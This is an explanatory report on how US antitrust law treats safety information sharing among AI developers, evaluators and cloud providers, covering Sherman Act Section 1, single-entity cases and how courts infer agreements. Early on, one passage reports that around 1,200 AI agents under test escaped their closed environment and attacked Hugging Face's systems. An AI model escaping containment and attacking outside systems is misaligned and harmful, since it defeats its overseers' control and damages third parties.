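# Antitrust law and information sharing among AI developers, evaluators and compute providers

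## Who shares what in frontier AI, and how the law on collusion works

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids rival firms from colluding at their customers' expense. The best-known offence is price fixing, but the law also covers agreements to produce less, to divide up customers and, in some circumstances, merely to exchange sensitive information. The companies that build the most capable AI models are rivals. Each learns things about the dangers of its models that could help the others prevent harm, but sharing them means talking to competitors about products that may still be in development.

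### The parties and what they could tell one another

Three kinds of organisation share information in frontier AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models, red-team them (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses) or audit the developer's safety practices. Compute providers rent out the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run their models.

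Developers have the most to exchange. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near misses, methods for making models behave as intended, shared computing capacity for safety work, common technical standards and agreements to pause development. A second team tends to find flaws that the first overlooked, which is partly why OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models in 2025. Incident reports let one company learn from another's failure. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any developer running similar tests would want to know how the agents escaped.

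Companies can detect some threats only by sharing information with each other. In adversarial distillation, an outsider sends a model a large number of queries, often through many accounts at several companies, and trains a copy on its answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank's list of clues that would expose such a campaign, including account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed (scrambled) prompts.

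An evaluator that works for several developers could warn all of them when one model shows a dangerous ability. It may also see much more than test scores. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to a company's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. A compute provider could report an intrusion or an AI agent running on its machines without permission. But its records also show how much capacity each customer rents and when, and a rival might use them to guess the size and timing of that customer's next model. Some providers also hold stakes in their customers. The blog post *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27%.

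### What Section 1 forbids

The main American rule on collusion is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". Taken literally, those words would prohibit most business contracts, since a promise to sell goods to one buyer restrains their sale to another. Courts therefore read Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, and a plaintiff has to prove two elements.

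One element of a Section 1 violation is an agreement between separate firms. Lawyers call this concerted action, meaning conduct that joins separate centres of economic decision-making. A developer that delays a model purely on its own judgment does not violate Section 1, even if its customers are worse off. An agreement need not be written or signed. The Department of Justice (DOJ) manual that Felstead quotes describes a meeting of minds between competitors and treats the agreement itself as the offence, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out.

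The other element is that the agreement restrains competition unreasonably, and courts have three ways of deciding that.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, without examining its effects. The rule ordinarily covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Good motives do not excuse such agreements. In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), which Felstead cites, a federal appeals court held that it would have been a legal error even to consider the claimed benefits of price fixing. In Felstead's AI example, two developers who agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price are still fixing prices, even if they do it so that both can keep paying for safety research.

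US courts judge most antitrust cases under the rule of reason. They look at the purpose and effect of the particular agreement and ask whether its benefits to competition outweigh its harms. One unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to weighing competitive harm against any other kind of benefit, saying that the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out. Just Security likewise warns that public-safety justifications fare badly under the rule of reason. So a developer defending an exchange of threat reports would do better to show that it makes AI products more secure and more attractive to buyers than to show only that it makes the world safer.

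The quick look falls between the two. A court uses it when, in the words of *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that the arrangement harms customers. The court then presumes the harm without a full study of the market, though it still hears the defendant's justification.

The choice among these methods often decides the case, because a defendant under the per se rule cannot justify the agreement by showing that it benefits competition. Courts do not apply that rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist unless rivals cooperated. The Supreme Court gave the second reason in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football, where teams must agree on the rules before they can sell a game. Developers could reasonably argue that the rule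 of reason should apply to an exchange of technical safety information. A pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow or delay the development or release of models, looks much more like a restriction of output.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case over the same conduct, and a settlement with one does not necessarily bind the others.

| Plaintiff | Legal route | What the defendant faces |
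|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Sherman Act, in civil or criminal court | Court orders; fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for a person; up to ten years in prison |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition | Civil proceedings only |
| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law on behalf of residents, or the state's own antitrust law | Damages for residents, and whatever state law adds |
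| Injured businesses and individuals | Federal or state antitrust law | Under federal law, three times the loss, plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee |

Prison is the least likely of these risks for a safety team. According to the archived government fact sheet *FactSheet AntiTrust*, criminal cases typically concern clear and intentional violations such as price fixing and bid rigging. In those cases the maximum fine can rise above $100 million, to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss.

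Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases, according to FTC guidance, so private suits are the more likely risk. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code gives anyone injured in "business or property" four years to sue for triple damages, and it entitles successful plaintiffs, but not successful defendants, to attorney's fees. In a hypothetical case where an unlawful agreement cost two million subscribers $30 each, the $60 million loss would lead to a judgment of $180 million, before fees.

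A suit of this kind was filed in September 2026. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers filed a proposed nationwide class action against the four companies, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that AI may pose safety risks but argue that an agreement to slow down still restricts competition, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They rely largely on public statements, so the filing shows how little evidence it takes to prompt a suit, though not whether their claims have merit.

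### Whether legal doubt stops cooperation

Legal risk can stop companies from sharing information even when sharing it would be lawful. For example, a researcher might find a way round her own model's safeguards that probably works on a rival's model too, and ask the company's lawyer whether she may call her counterpart there. The call could prevent an attack, which would benefit the public and the rival's customers, but if a plaintiff later built a complaint around it, her employer would pay for the defence, win or lose. With the invented figures above, even a one-in-twenty chance of losing $180 million is an expected cost of $9 million, and the company would get almost none of the benefit. A careful lawyer may therefore refuse a call that is very probably legal, and a busy researcher may stop asking.

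The most specific evidence of how antitrust law affects this cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which several large developers exchange safety information. Just Security reports his testimony that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had described the same companies sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Together, the two accounts suggest that the companies cooperated cautiously on detection but did not begin discussing countermeasures.

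Individual companies' statements are vaguer. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help settle whether and how developers can collaborate on safety standards. Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Neither statement gives an example of an exchange that lawyers blocked. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

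There is even less evidence of what in-house counsel advise. An article in Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, frequently name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason developers do not collaborate more. This account is second-hand, and the people relaying it have a stake in the bill the article supports, because they drafted an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, also quoted in the article, predicted that risk-averse legal teams would allow little contact between ordinary employees of different developers.

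A similar concern is better documented in cybersecurity. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information on cyber threats because they had "been counseled" that doing so might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies issued a joint statement to reassure them, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a statute the next year. This makes the claims about AI more believable, although it involved other firms and a less contested kind of information.

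However, there is evidence that developers are already cooperating without an antitrust exemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company saw no need to wait for one before starting work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Anthropic has also set up Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses one of its models to find security flaws. ProMarket describes 40 powerful firms sharing technical data within it, at some antitrust risk. Stanley Woodward, head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports his remark, adds that private litigants may sue even where the agencies would not.

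The evidence supports the claim that legal advice slows and narrows some exchanges, most clearly on distillation. It does not establish the Just Security article's stronger claim that antitrust fear is a central obstacle. None of these accounts gives the number of exchanges that lawyers stopped or separates fear of a lawsuit from ordinary reluctance to help a competitor, which the article concedes may play a part. Companies that want an exemption also have a reason to describe the present law as an obstacle.

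### The running case

The following facts are invented, and each later step of the analysis returns to them.

Developers A, B and C hold 40%, 30% and 15% of a market for access to frontier models, and smaller firms share the remaining 15%. A, B and C want to exchange safety test results and threat reports, which describe attempts to misuse or copy their models, through one evaluator. A cloud provider that sells its own models in competition with all three developers owns 25% of B.

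A lawyer advising the group would take the questions in this order:

1. Are the parties separate firms, or does the cloud provider's stake make it and B one firm?
2. Have the separate firms agreed on anything? If not, Section 1 does not apply.
3. How does US law judge an exchange of information between competitors?
4. Which threat reports and test results can they share, and which would reveal prices, costs or plans?
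5. Does the evaluator in the middle lower the risk, or does it become the channel for collusion? What may the cloud provider see?
6. Does the exchange lead to a limit on what anyone develops or releases, or when?
7. Which answers change under EU or UK law?
8. What assurance can the group get from the authorities before it starts?
9. If that assurance falls short, what should a new safe harbour, a set of conditions that shields conduct from challenge, contain?

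## Deciding whether the parties are one firm or several

Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate firms, so a lawyer must first determine whether the parties are one firm or several. Colleagues at one company can agree on a price or a release date without violating it, but two rivals that do the same may end up in court. Companies linked by shareholdings are harder to classify, and frontier AI has many of them because cloud companies invest in developers and developers buy other companies.

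Under the single-entity doctrine, US courts treat a parent and the companies it controls as one firm, so they cannot conspire with each other. Hovenkamp and Leslie (2011) point out in *The Firm as Cartel Manager* that this treatment in effect immunises price increases and output cuts that a court would otherwise at least examine. However, the doctrine covers only dealings inside the firm. Google's AI researchers may discuss anything with the rest of Google, but OpenAI is still a rival when they share information with it.

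### A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary

The modern doctrine comes from *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a Supreme Court case about steel tubing. Copperweld had bought a tubing business called Regal and moved it into a new, wholly owned subsidiary. When a former Regal executive set up a competitor, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the competitor's equipment supplier. The supplier cancelled the order two days later, and the competitor opened nine months late. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and the tripled damages came to about $7.5 million. The jury cleared the supplier, so the verdict rested on a conspiracy between a parent and its own subsidiary.

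The Supreme Court threw out the verdict. It held that a parent and a wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", since every dollar the subsidiary earns belongs to the parent. It also reasoned that even a parent that lets its subsidiary run itself can take full control whenever the subsidiary stops serving the parent's interests. An agreement between the two therefore does not bring together businesses that previously pursued different goals.

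Regal's history showed why incorporation should not matter. Its previous owner had run it for four years as an unincorporated division, and lawyers generally accepted that a company could not conspire with its own division. Copperweld had incorporated Regal without making it any more dangerous to competitors. The Court reasoned that if liability depended on incorporation, parent companies would turn their subsidiaries back into divisions.

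The majority admitted that its rule leaves a gap, because one large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller firms acting together, but Section 1 covers only the two firms. The Court accepted this gap because judging every decision of a single firm for reasonableness would discourage hard competition. Section 2 of the Sherman Act still applies to a single firm that monopolises a market or threatens to. Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the rule of reason could already protect efficient cooperation within a corporate family, and that keeping a newcomer out of the market had little to do with efficiency.

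### Joint ventures that set their own prices

Two companies can also create a third and run part of their business through it. Texaco and Shell did this in 1998 with Equilon, which refined and sold gasoline in the western United States under both brand names and set one price for both. Service station owners sued the parents for price fixing. An appeals court held the pricing illegal per se, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006).

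Texaco and Shell no longer competed with each other in the market served by their joint venture, Equilon. They had pooled their capital and shared the risk of loss and the chance of profit, so the Supreme Court regarded Equilon's pricing as "little more than price setting by a single entity" (quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Upholds Joint Venture Product Pricing*). Pricing its own gasoline was also Equilon's core activity. As Troutman's *Antitrust* explains, Equilon therefore did not need the justification that a venture must give when it restricts what its owners do outside the venture.

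The ruling is narrower than the phrase "single entity" suggests. It removed the per se rule from the case, but a plaintiff can still challenge the formation of such a venture under the rule of reason. The law firm Proskauer reads the decision as protecting a venture's own pricing unless someone challenges the venture itself, although the opinion did not rule out a rule-of-reason challenge to the pricing too.

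For AI companies that jointly own a business, the practical question is which products they have stopped selling separately. Suppose two developers move all their work on detecting AI-generated images into a jointly owned company and stop selling detectors themselves. That company can probably set the detector's price, but it could not safely set the prices of the owners' chatbots, because the owners would still compete to sell them.

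### The test in American Needle

The Supreme Court gave its fullest account of the test in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The 32 National Football League (NFL) teams each own their name, colours and logo. In 1963 they formed a company, NFL Properties, to license these for caps, jerseys and other goods. In 2000 they voted to let it grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok the sole right to make team headwear for ten years. American Needle, a hat maker, lost its licence as a result and sued. Two lower courts held that the teams acted as one firm when they licensed their trademarks.

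All nine justices disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, who had dissented in the 1984 case. They held that the question is whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests" in a way that "deprives the marketplace of independent centers of decisionmaking". The New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are two possible suppliers of trademarks to a company that makes hats. Each team could license its own logo and keep the profit, and the joint licence ended that choice.

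Legal form does not settle the question, because a misleading form can hide either answer. In *United States v. Sealy* (1967), a group of mattress makers controlled a single corporation, Sealy, which licensed a trademark to them and told each where it could operate. The Court treated Sealy as an instrument of the manufacturers. In *Sunkist Growers v. Winckler & Smith* (1962), the same farmers owned three agricultural cooperatives, and the Court, applying a special immunity for cooperatives, treated all three as one organisation. (EU law asks a similar question through the concept of an "undertaking", an economic unit that may contain several companies.)

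The NFL argued that NFL Properties was a separate corporation that pursued the teams' common interest in promoting football. The Court answered that members of every cartel have a common interest, usually at the expense of their customers. It also said that a joint venture under one management can be a better tool for a cartel than a loose agreement, because members find it harder to cheat. The Court was not persuaded by the teams' decades of marketing their logos together, or by the fact that no team can play football alone. It reasoned that an agreement between nut makers and bolt makers falls under Section 1 even though nuts and bolts only work together.

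Equilon and NFL Properties look similar in form, and CCBJ's *The Majority-Owned Venture* reports that lawyers still debate how to reconcile the two decisions. The most useful difference is that the football teams kept their trademarks and could have resumed licensing them separately at any time, whereas Texaco and Shell had moved the competing business itself into Equilon.

Because the 32 teams lost on this point, a court still had to decide whether their joint licence was reasonable, and therefore lawful. Their need to cooperate did not make them one firm, but it could still count in their favour at that stage.

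### Why an industry body is not one firm

An industry body usually has its own legal personality, staff and bank account, but its members remain separate firms. When they use it to decide how each of them will compete, they are making an agreement among themselves. In *American Needle* the Court cited earlier cases in which it had treated the conduct of a single organisation as an agreement among its competing members. Those cases involved societies of engineers, doctors, dentists and lawyers, as well as several trade groups.

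Non-profit status does not change this. The NFL teams had given most of the revenue from NFL Properties to charity or shared it equally, and the Court still treated the company's licensing decisions as the teams' own. Part of the reason was that each team voted with its own business in mind, and could gain from a licensing decision even if NFL Properties earned nothing from it.

The Frontier Model Forum makes some decisions that concern only itself, such as hiring a director or renting an office. Suppose its members' representatives voted that no member would release a model with a certain hacking ability until every member had completed the same test. Each developer owns its model, would otherwise choose its own release date and would bear its own losses from waiting. The vote would therefore be an agreement among the developers, even if the minutes recorded it as a decision of the Forum.

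A recommendation written by an industry body's own staff is harder to classify. The Court found NFL Properties a closer question than the teams because it had its own management and most of its revenue was shared equally among the teams. But the teams made the licensing decisions and owned the trademarks. An AI safety body could argue more convincingly that it had acted alone if its board included no developers' employees and its members had no vote on its recommendations. Its members would still be separate firms, so a promise among them to follow a recommendation would fall under Section 1.

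### When one company owns part of another

*Copperweld* covered only a wholly owned subsidiary, and the Court expressly left partial ownership undecided. Lower courts have since disagreed about it. *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability* (Meyers, 2001) sorts most of their decisions into two approaches.

Some courts treat a parent and subsidiary as one firm only if the parent owns so close to 100% that the difference is trivial, which lawyers call the de minimis approach. These courts reason that if outsiders own a quarter of a subsidiary, a decision that suits the parent may hurt those outsiders, so the parent and subsidiary no longer have identical interests. Other courts ask only whether the parent has legal control, which usually means more than half of the votes. They consider the parent's power to step in enough, because the subsidiary cannot pursue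 a separate course for long.

The results diverge widely in the cases that Meyers and CCBJ collect. Most of these are trial court decisions, which do not bind other courts.

| Parent's stake | Case | One firm? |
|---|---|---|
| 99.92% | *Siegel Transfer v. Carrier Express* (1995) | Yes |
| 97.5% | *Aspen Title v. Jeld-Wen* (1987) | Yes |
| 91.9% | *Leaco v. General Electric* (1990) | Yes |
| 80% | *Bell Atlantic v. Hitachi* (1994) | Yes |
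| 79% of the equity, all of the votes | *Tunis Brothers v. Ford* (1985; later vacated on other grounds) | No |
| 75% and 60% | *Aspen Title v. Jeld-Wen* (1987), two other subsidiaries | No |
| 72.5% | *Livingston Downs v. Jefferson Downs* (2002) | Yes, if the parent has control |
| 70% to 100% of the votes | *Coast Cities v. Navistar* (1995) | Yes |
| 54% | *American Vision Centers v. Cohen* (1989) | No |
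| 51% | *Novatel v. Cellular Telephone Supply* (1986) | Yes |
| 32.6% | *Sonitrol v. AT&T* (1986) | No |

The court in *Novatel* treated a parent and its 51%-owned subsidiary as one firm, but the court in *Aspen Title* did not do the same for a parent with 75%. The *Novatel* court found that the parent could intervene at any time, even though one investment group held the other 49% and a contract described the subsidiary as an independent contractor. In *American Vision Centers* the court accepted that 54% gave control but objected that the other 46% of the stock represented a different economic interest.

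When one company owns less than half of another, the cases more consistently treat them as separate firms. In *Sonitrol*, the court held that AT&T could conspire with companies it may well have controlled in practice, because those companies' boards had the legal power to choose a different course. The Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *Timken Roller Bearing v. United States* (1951), where an American company owned 30% of one foreign partner and 50% of another. The Court later noted in *Copperweld* that the American company had controlled neither partner.

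A minority owner could cite one Supreme Court decision in its favour, *United States v. Citizens & Southern National Bank* (1975). A large Atlanta bank had sponsored a group of suburban banks, which used its logo and services. The Atlanta bank held as much of each one's stock as the law allowed, and friendly investors held much of the rest. The Court looked at the economic substance and did not require the suburban banks to compete with their sponsor, since the sponsor had never set them up as competitors. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a cloud company that buys shares in an AI developer already competing with it.

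Meyers proposes a stricter version of the control approach, under which a parent needs more than half of the common stock as well as legal control of the votes. If the subsidiary's rules require a larger majority for fundamental decisions such as a merger, the parent must hold that majority too. This would be a sensible check for AI companies, where a holder's share of the profits can differ from its share of the votes. The test would exclude both an investor with 60% of the common stock and no votes and a founder with every vote but only 10% of the common stock.

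Since 2010, companies have been less certain whether they count as one firm with the ventures they majority-own. CCBJ argues that a majority-owned venture passes the *Copperweld* test because its main owner can dictate what it does, but may fail the *American Needle* test because it brings together owners with separate businesses. The Department of Justice's 1988 guidelines were more permissive and treated any subsidiary as part of the parent if the parent held more than half of the voting stock. The department later withdrew those guidelines for unrelated reasons. *The Copperweld Question* lists other tests that courts have tried, including a weighing of several factors, a forced-takeover test and a requirement of identical ownership.

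If one company owns more than 90% of another, a cautious lawyer would treat the two as probably one firm. If it owns between 50% and 90%, the lawyer would expect the answer to depend on which court hears the case. If it owns less than 50%, the lawyer would treat them as two firms.

### Applying the test to AI companies

The table below applies these rules to some of the links between AI companies. The last column shows how certain each answer is and any facts that could change it.

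| Companies | Ownership link | One firm? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | DeepMind is Google's own AI laboratory | Yes | High |
| SpaceX and xAI, since their combination | One corporate group | Yes | High, if no outside investor kept shares in xAI itself |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Roughly 27%, according to aicentral | No | High, unless Microsoft also has legal control |
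| Amazon and Anthropic | Minority stake | No | Fairly high; depends on voting rights |
| Google and Anthropic | Minority stake | No | Fairly high; depends on voting rights |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face, before closing | An agreement to buy | No | High |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face, after closing | Ownership by Nvidia | Yes | High, if Nvidia acquires all the shares |

The conclusions about the minority stakes are more certain than the percentages they rest on. Microsoft's percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues shares to other investors, so anyone relying on it should check the companies' filings for the current figure. But Microsoft would have to nearly double its stake to reach the 51% held in *Novatel*, the smallest stake with which a parent won in the table of cases.

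Microsoft also has contractual rights to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032 and to a share of its revenue through 2030, aicentral reports. The blog post argues that cross-holdings of this kind align the companies' incentives even without an agreement. Even if they do, that does not make the companies one firm, just as partly shared interests did not make the NFL teams one firm. A minority owner that competes with the company it partly owns also has a reason to want weaker competition between them, so a court could treat Microsoft's stake as grounds for suspicion.

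Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to the same post. That figure doesn't show what percentage Amazon owns or what voting rights it has, but it is some evidence that Amazon doesn't control Anthropic. A company that controls another normally adds the subsidiary's revenue and costs to its own accounts, and doesn't normally book a gain when the subsidiary becomes more valuable. Google's position is more delicate than Amazon's because Google also trains frontier models. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic exchange test results, they are two competitors exchanging information, whatever Google's investment is worth.

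Before SpaceX and xAI combined, it was less clear whether they counted as one firm. Elon Musk led both, and Meyers reasons that two companies with the same sole owner cannot conspire with each other. But both also had other investors, whose interests could differ between the companies, so a court might have allowed a Section 1 claim over a deal between them.

Nvidia, the chip maker, and Hugging Face remain two firms until their deal closes. A signed purchase agreement does not give the buyer the power to run the target, whose directors still answer to its existing shareholders. If the two coordinate prices or customers before closing, which lawyers call gun-jumping, they risk liability even if the authorities later approve the deal. After closing, such coordination takes place within a single firm.

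### What a takeover changes

An acquisition can quickly change which companies count as one firm, as OpenAI's dispute with Cursor shows. Cursor makes a tool for writing software and gave its customers access to OpenAI's models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI decided to end that access.

Before the purchase, Cursor was OpenAI's customer and had no corporate tie to xAI, OpenAI's rival. An agreement between Cursor and xAI about which developers' models to leave out of the tool would have been between two separate firms. Once SpaceX, which owns xAI, also owns all of Cursor, the same decision is internal and Section 1 does not apply to it. OpenAI's contract with Cursor is then with a competitor's subsidiary, and xAI's staff could get access to anything confidential that OpenAI gave Cursor unless a contract or an internal barrier prevents it.

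OpenAI's decision to cut Cursor off also involves only one firm, provided OpenAI made it alone. Section 1 would not cover it, though Section 2 could if OpenAI were monopolising a market or threatening to. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate firms, and neither is affiliated with Cursor's new owner, so Section 1 would cover an agreement between them to drop Cursor.

Competitors cannot solve every problem under Section 1 of the Sherman Act by merging. A takeover does not remove liability for earlier conduct, and it can itself be illegal. In *Copperweld* the Court stressed that Section 1 and Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, both apply when one company first acquires control of another.

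A group that shares safety information should have an agreement that requires members to give notice before a change of ownership and lets the others suspend the exchange until they know who will see their reports. A developer that was willing to send threat reports to an independent start-up may not want them to reach the start-up's new parent company.

### The cloud provider's stake in developer B

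In the running case, the cloud provider and B are almost certainly two firms. The provider's 25% stake is smaller than the 32.6% stake in *Sonitrol*, where even practical control was not enough to make the parties one firm. The owners of the other 75% also have a separate interest in how B performs.

Some invented figures show how those interests can conflict. Suppose a delay to B's next model would cost B $100 million in profit and bring the provider $40 million in extra sales of its own models. The provider would lose $25 million through its shares in B but gain $40 million in its own business, for a net gain of $15 million. B's other owners would lose $75 million. If the provider owned all of B, the same delay would leave it $60 million worse off, so it would have no reason to want one.

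A lawyer should still read the shareholders' agreement before relying on the 25%. If the agreement lets the provider appoint most of B's directors, the provider could argue for single-entity treatment in a court that follows the control approach. A court that follows the de minimis approach, or one that adopted Meyers's proposal, would reject the argument. A right to veto a merger would not help much, since it lets the provider block one decision but not run the company.

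A and C have no ownership link to anyone in the group, and the evaluator is independent. The three developers, the evaluator and the cloud provider are therefore five separate parties to the exchange. The provider and B cannot treat their conversations about it as internal. If the provider bought the rest of B, there would be four parties, but A and C would then be sharing reports with a larger competitor, and the purchase would have to pass merger review.

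## Deciding whether there is an agreement

Separate firms violate Section 1 only if they have agreed on something. Colluding firms rarely write their agreement down, so judges usually have to work out whether similar behaviour came from a shared commitment or from each firm reacting separately to the same facts. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court described an agreement as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Two developers who both think AI is advancing too fast have no agreement until they commit to doing something about it together.

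### How courts infer an agreement

Direct evidence proves an agreement without any inference. An email listing the terms would count, as would testimony from someone who was present when the parties agreed. Most plaintiffs have no direct evidence when they sue, so they start from parallel conduct, meaning that rivals did much the same thing at about the same time.

Parallel conduct is not enough by itself to prove an agreement, as the Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). Suppose a petrol station raises its price by five cents, and the owner across the road reads the sign and does the same. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. Drivers may pay as much as if the owners had conspired, but each owner chose independently, and a court could hardly order the second to ignore the first one's prices.

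Plaintiffs therefore look for plus factors, which are additional facts that make an agreement more likely than a series of independent choices. The most persuasive is usually an act that would have hurt the company if its rivals had not done the same. Others include a sudden break with past practice, private contact just before the change and an official explanation that turns out to be false. A market with few sellers is also a plus factor, but a weaker one, because rivals there can easily follow one another without an agreement.

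Meeting with competitors is weak evidence of an agreement. In *In re Musical Instruments* (2015), buyers alleged that guitar makers had agreed to stop shops from advertising discounts. The makers had attended the same trade meetings and adopted similar policies over several years. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because each maker could have given in separately to pressure from the same large retailer. The decision binds federal trial courts in California.

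### What plaintiffs must allege at the start

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) sets the standard that a complaint must meet before the plaintiffs can demand the defendants' documents. Telephone and internet customers had sued the regional companies that once held local monopolies. A 1996 law had opened those markets to competition, but the companies mostly stayed out of one another's territory. The customers also quoted the head of Qwest, one of the companies, as saying that competing in another company's territory might turn "a quick dollar" but "that doesn't make it right".

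The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. It held that a complaint must allege enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to make an agreement plausible. Former monopolists had obvious independent reasons to stay in their own territories, and the Qwest remark did not change that. The Court also worried that defendants might settle weak cases to avoid the cost of searching their files for years.

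A judge can find an agreement plausible without finding it probable, and a recent case shows how much parallel conduct can be enough. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a suit against twelve makers of containerboard, the material used for cardboard boxes. The buyers alleged that the makers had at least 85% of the market and had raised prices in seven rounds since November 2020, by about 30% in total. In the first round the makers raised prices by $50 a ton on the same day, after two and a half years without an industry increase. The makers blamed the pandemic and the price of old cardboard. In September 2026 the judge found an agreement plausible for six of the seven rounds and allowed the case to continue.

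Plaintiffs who survive this stage may still lose. In 2010, an appeals court let a complaint over text message prices proceed against four mobile carriers. The plaintiffs alleged that the carriers had exchanged price information through a trade association and then raised prices together. Five years later, the same court ruled for the carriers because the evidence was as consistent with independent decisions as with an agreement.

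### Invitations that nobody accepts

If one chief executive urges another to raise prices and the other refuses, they have no agreement and Section 1 does not apply. The FTC can still act, because it treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act.

An invitation to collude can be public. Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, had been in a price war with its only major competitor in that business. In 2004 its chief executive told investment analysts on a conference call what prices Valassis would offer, and warned that the price war would resume if the competitor did not respond in kind. The FTC considered this far more detail than investors needed. Valassis settled in 2006 and accepted an order not to repeat the conduct. In 2010 the FTC settled a similar case with U-Haul, whose chairman had told managers to encourage a rival truck-rental company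 to follow its price increases.

Most of these cases have ended in settlements, so judges have rarely tested the FTC's theory. They usually result in an order about future conduct, and private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act. An invitation can also amount to attempted monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act if the two companies together would dominate the market. An appeals court accepted the Section 2 theory in 1984, after the head of American Airlines told the head of Braniff, who was recording the call, to raise his fares by 20%.

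### Where the developers' public statements fall

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The frameworks resemble one another, but this is parallel conduct with an innocent explanation, because each company has its own reasons to publish one, and sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 that they would. It would look more like an agreement if the companies had exchanged drafts and settled on a common threshold for withholding a model.

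Conditional statements need more careful wording. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can make that decision alone, but if it announced that it would delay a particular model for as long as its rivals delayed theirs, the FTC could call the announcement an invitation to collude.

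The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026 has better legal protection. Senior staff at several developers signed it, calling on the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development, the Associated Press reported. Under a doctrine that began with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The doctrine does not cover a private agreement to slow down while they wait for the law. The letter would be more damaging evidence against the companies if their managements had approved the signatures and then discussed what each company would do in the meantime.

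Amodei's September essay comes closer to an invitation, because it proposed joint action and its readers included the people who could take that action. But he published it openly, gave safety reasons and asked the government to permit the conversations first. A private message to the same three rivals proposing a length of delay would be much riskier legally.

The replies are harder to dismiss because they might count as acceptance. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). In ordinary English, that may mean only that he shared Amodei's opinion. But he also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and added that "we will do the same". That is a public promise to match a rival's commitment, but it concerns who may inspect OpenAI,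 not how fast it will build. A reply that named a date or a limit on training would have brought the exchange much closer to a pacing agreement.

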